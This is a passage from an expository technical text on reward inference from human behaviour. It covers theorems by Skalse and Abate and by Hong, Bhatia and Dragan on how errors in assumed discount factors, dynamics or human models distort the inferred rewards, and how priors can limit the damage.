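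The paper's example for the dynamics is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, or diagonally up or down to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any rightward move. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under either function, and the averages for the other actions also match, so the agent behaves the same way under both. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent can only move straight, and the two reward functions favour opposite directions.

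To prove the result for discount factors, suppose the learner assumes γ₁, the person uses a different value γ₂, and an agent later uses the reward with γ₃. Then γ₃ must differ from at least one of γ₁ and γ₂.

- If it differs from γ₂, the person's own behaviour is consistent with reward functions that disagree about the best policy under γ₃. No learner could tell which is right.
- If it differs from γ₁, the learner's model treats as interchangeable some reward functions that disagree under γ₃. It could then go wrong even on data that fit the model perfectly.

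The proof for the dynamics has the same form. It covers any model that predicts behaviour from Q-values, because redistribution doesn't change Q-values. Neither proof depends on the size of the error, so a small error has no better guarantee than a large one.

The size of the resulting mistake can also be large. Skalse and Abate measure it with a distance that removes shaping and redistribution, scales both reward functions to the same length and compares what is left. It is 0 when the rankings agree and 1 when they are opposite. With any error in γ or the dynamics, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, and at that distance the reward functions are nearly unrelated. (The result for γ excludes environments where the agent's actions never affect what happens next.)

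Even a perfect model of the person gives no guarantee in a new environment. If the dynamics or discount factor there differ at all, then for any true reward function, the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour include pairs whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself. If β is 1 and left is worth 0.001 more than right, a person goes left 50.025 per cent of the time. If right is worth 0.001 more, that falls to 49.975 per cent. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This is less alarming than the discount result because the person hardly cares which way she goes. The distance counts the reversal as the largest possible mistake because it ignores scale.

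### A bound on the reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a slightly wrong model of a person leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward. They study the single best-fitting reward function rather than a posterior. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, and model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's.

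The first result is negative and applies to problems with continuous actions. For any model of human behaviour and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward. The demonstrated actions are this person's most likely ones, yet inferring the reward with the model gives a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

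In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn more if her reward parameter is near 0, and high numbers earn more if it is near 1. She picks exactly 1, so the learner infers a parameter near 1. Her parameter is actually near 0, but people with such a parameter greatly overrate numbers in a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so narrow, overrating it hardly changes her overall behaviour. She would rarely pick a number inside it, so a larger sample of her choices would look quite different. They therefore consider the case unlikely in practice.

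Their positive result needs two conditions:

1. Exactly one reward function fits the demonstrations best under the true model of the person.
2. Under both the true and the assumed model, the log-probability of every action curves downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c in every direction. This is called strong log-concavity.

The expected squared reward error is then at most

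(2/c) × D,

where D is the model error at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives this bound. The inferred reward fits the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does under the assumed model. The improvement in average log-likelihood is at most D, because no prediction can beat the person's real action probabilities. By the second condition, moving a distance d away from the best fit lowers the average log-likelihood by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 is at most D. (The printed proof takes a longer route and treats one average as a divergence when it need not be one.)

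The cyclist example shows how little the bound guarantees when the model error is large. Suppose the program that assumes she knows about the cycle lane can choose any penalty for climbing, instead of one of three. With unlimited rides, it settles on 0.6 per metre, when the true penalty is 0.1. The model error at the true penalty is 1.84, and c is about 4.5 for the program's model over penalties from 0 to 0.6. The bound therefore allows an error of √(2 × 1.84/4.5) = 0.9, and the actual error is 0.5. Both are several times the true penalty. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the model error, so the model error would have to fall by a factor of 100 to reduce the permitted error to 0.09.

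Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for two common biases, using the maximum-causal-entropy model. For a person who discounts the future too heavily, D is at most

2|A|Rmax |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)],

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest reward. For a person with wrong beliefs about the dynamics, the bound is proportional to the largest error in those beliefs. Both bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are loose. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the first allows a divergence of 33. A model that guessed uniformly among the five actions could never have a divergence above 1.6.

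Hong and colleagues show that the second condition can fail, using a 3-by-3 grid where going up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition is plausible in simple cases. If raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further should not make them more likely to choose vanilla again.

As stated, the condition is also very strict. In a choice between two routes, it can hold with one unknown weight but not with two, because some combined change in the weights leaves the difference in reward between the routes unchanged. But the bound only requires the average log-likelihood to curve, so choices between different pairs of routes could together satisfy a weaker version of the condition.

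### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship between model error and reward error on three 8-by-4 grids with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a closer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go wrong, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. Others undervalued the future and stopped at the waypoint. In both cases, small model errors led to small reward errors.

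The results were similar in a spacecraft landing game with continuous actions, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. One kind of demonstrator misjudged the strength of the engines, and another was still learning to play.

Ten people provided human data by playing a version of the game with simpler controls. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate their combined play and treated it as the true model of a person. They then changed the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards this network, and the reward error fell as the assumed model got closer to it.

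This is encouraging, but the test made improvement easy. The assumed model moved directly towards the correct one and would match it exactly at the end. A better model of real people might correct one bias but leave another that the first had been cancelling out. Every task also had only one unknown reward parameter, so the experiments provide little evidence about problems where many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

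### Why one set of theorems sounds more hopeful

Two results on discount factors can both be right because their conditions differ. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in γ is small enough to be safe, whereas Hong and colleagues bound the damage in proportion to the error. Shaping changes the reward function without changing the likelihood. If the reward parameters allow shaping, the log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. This ambiguity causes the failure in Skalse and Abate's proof. Hong and colleagues exclude it by assuming a unique best fit, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

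The disagreement is about which assumptions are reasonable. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. They also object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing how policies are ranked, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

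That last objection is weaker when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and β is fixed. The true reward an agent loses by planning with slightly wrong weights is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the difference in feature counts between its behaviour and the best behaviour. An agent with a small error in its weights therefore loses little true reward in any environment where the feature counts are moderate. But Hong and colleagues agree that, in general, a new environment can amplify small errors in the reward, and they don't try to bound performance in new environments.

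The number of free parameters therefore determines which theorems are more relevant. Methods that give every state its own reward, such as PolicyWalk, allow a lot of shaping. A reward with three feature weights usually allows none, so the more optimistic bound may apply. But a short list of features is more likely to omit something the person cares about.

### What an informative prior changes

The worst-case theorems count every reward function that fits the behaviour. A posterior also weights each one by its prior probability. In the midpoint example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reversed the decision only because the altered reward function contained values near 1,000. If the prior limits every reward to between −10 and 10, the reward for the second step can change by at most 20, so the same discount error can shift the comparison by at most 0.2.

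Assumptions about the true reward alone would not be enough. Skalse and Abate point out that for every plausible true reward function, there is a misleading one that fits the behaviour equally well. The learner must also avoid returning the misleading one, and a prior can ensure this by giving such reward functions little probability. Skalse and Abate show that if a model is robust on a set of likely reward functions, and the learner always picks from that set when it can, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the true reward function is in the set. They leave the study of particular priors to future work.

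Restricting rewards to depend only on the state and action helps less than it seems to. It rules out redistribution alone, but shaping is still possible if it uses the average over next states, and that average depends on the dynamics. A good prior can keep the mistake small, but restricting the rewards is unlikely to make the ranking exactly right when the dynamics are wrong. For the Boltzmann model, that would require the error in the dynamics to have the same effect on behaviour as a change in β, for every reward function in the set.

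An agent with a posterior over reward functions can also be cautious where the plausible ones disagree, but this protection depends on the model of the person. If the model is right, the posterior leaves open exactly the differences between reward functions that the person's behaviour could not reveal. A model with the wrong discount factor shifts the uncertainty to other differences, so the agent may not be cautious where it should be.

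If two reward functions always predict the same behaviour, a mistake in their prior probabilities is permanent. If they predict different behaviour, a wrong model of the person can overwhelm even an excellent prior. Even if the route-planning program had initially considered the cyclist's true penalty for climbing, 0.1, a million times more probable than 0.5, about eight rides to work would make it favour 0.5.
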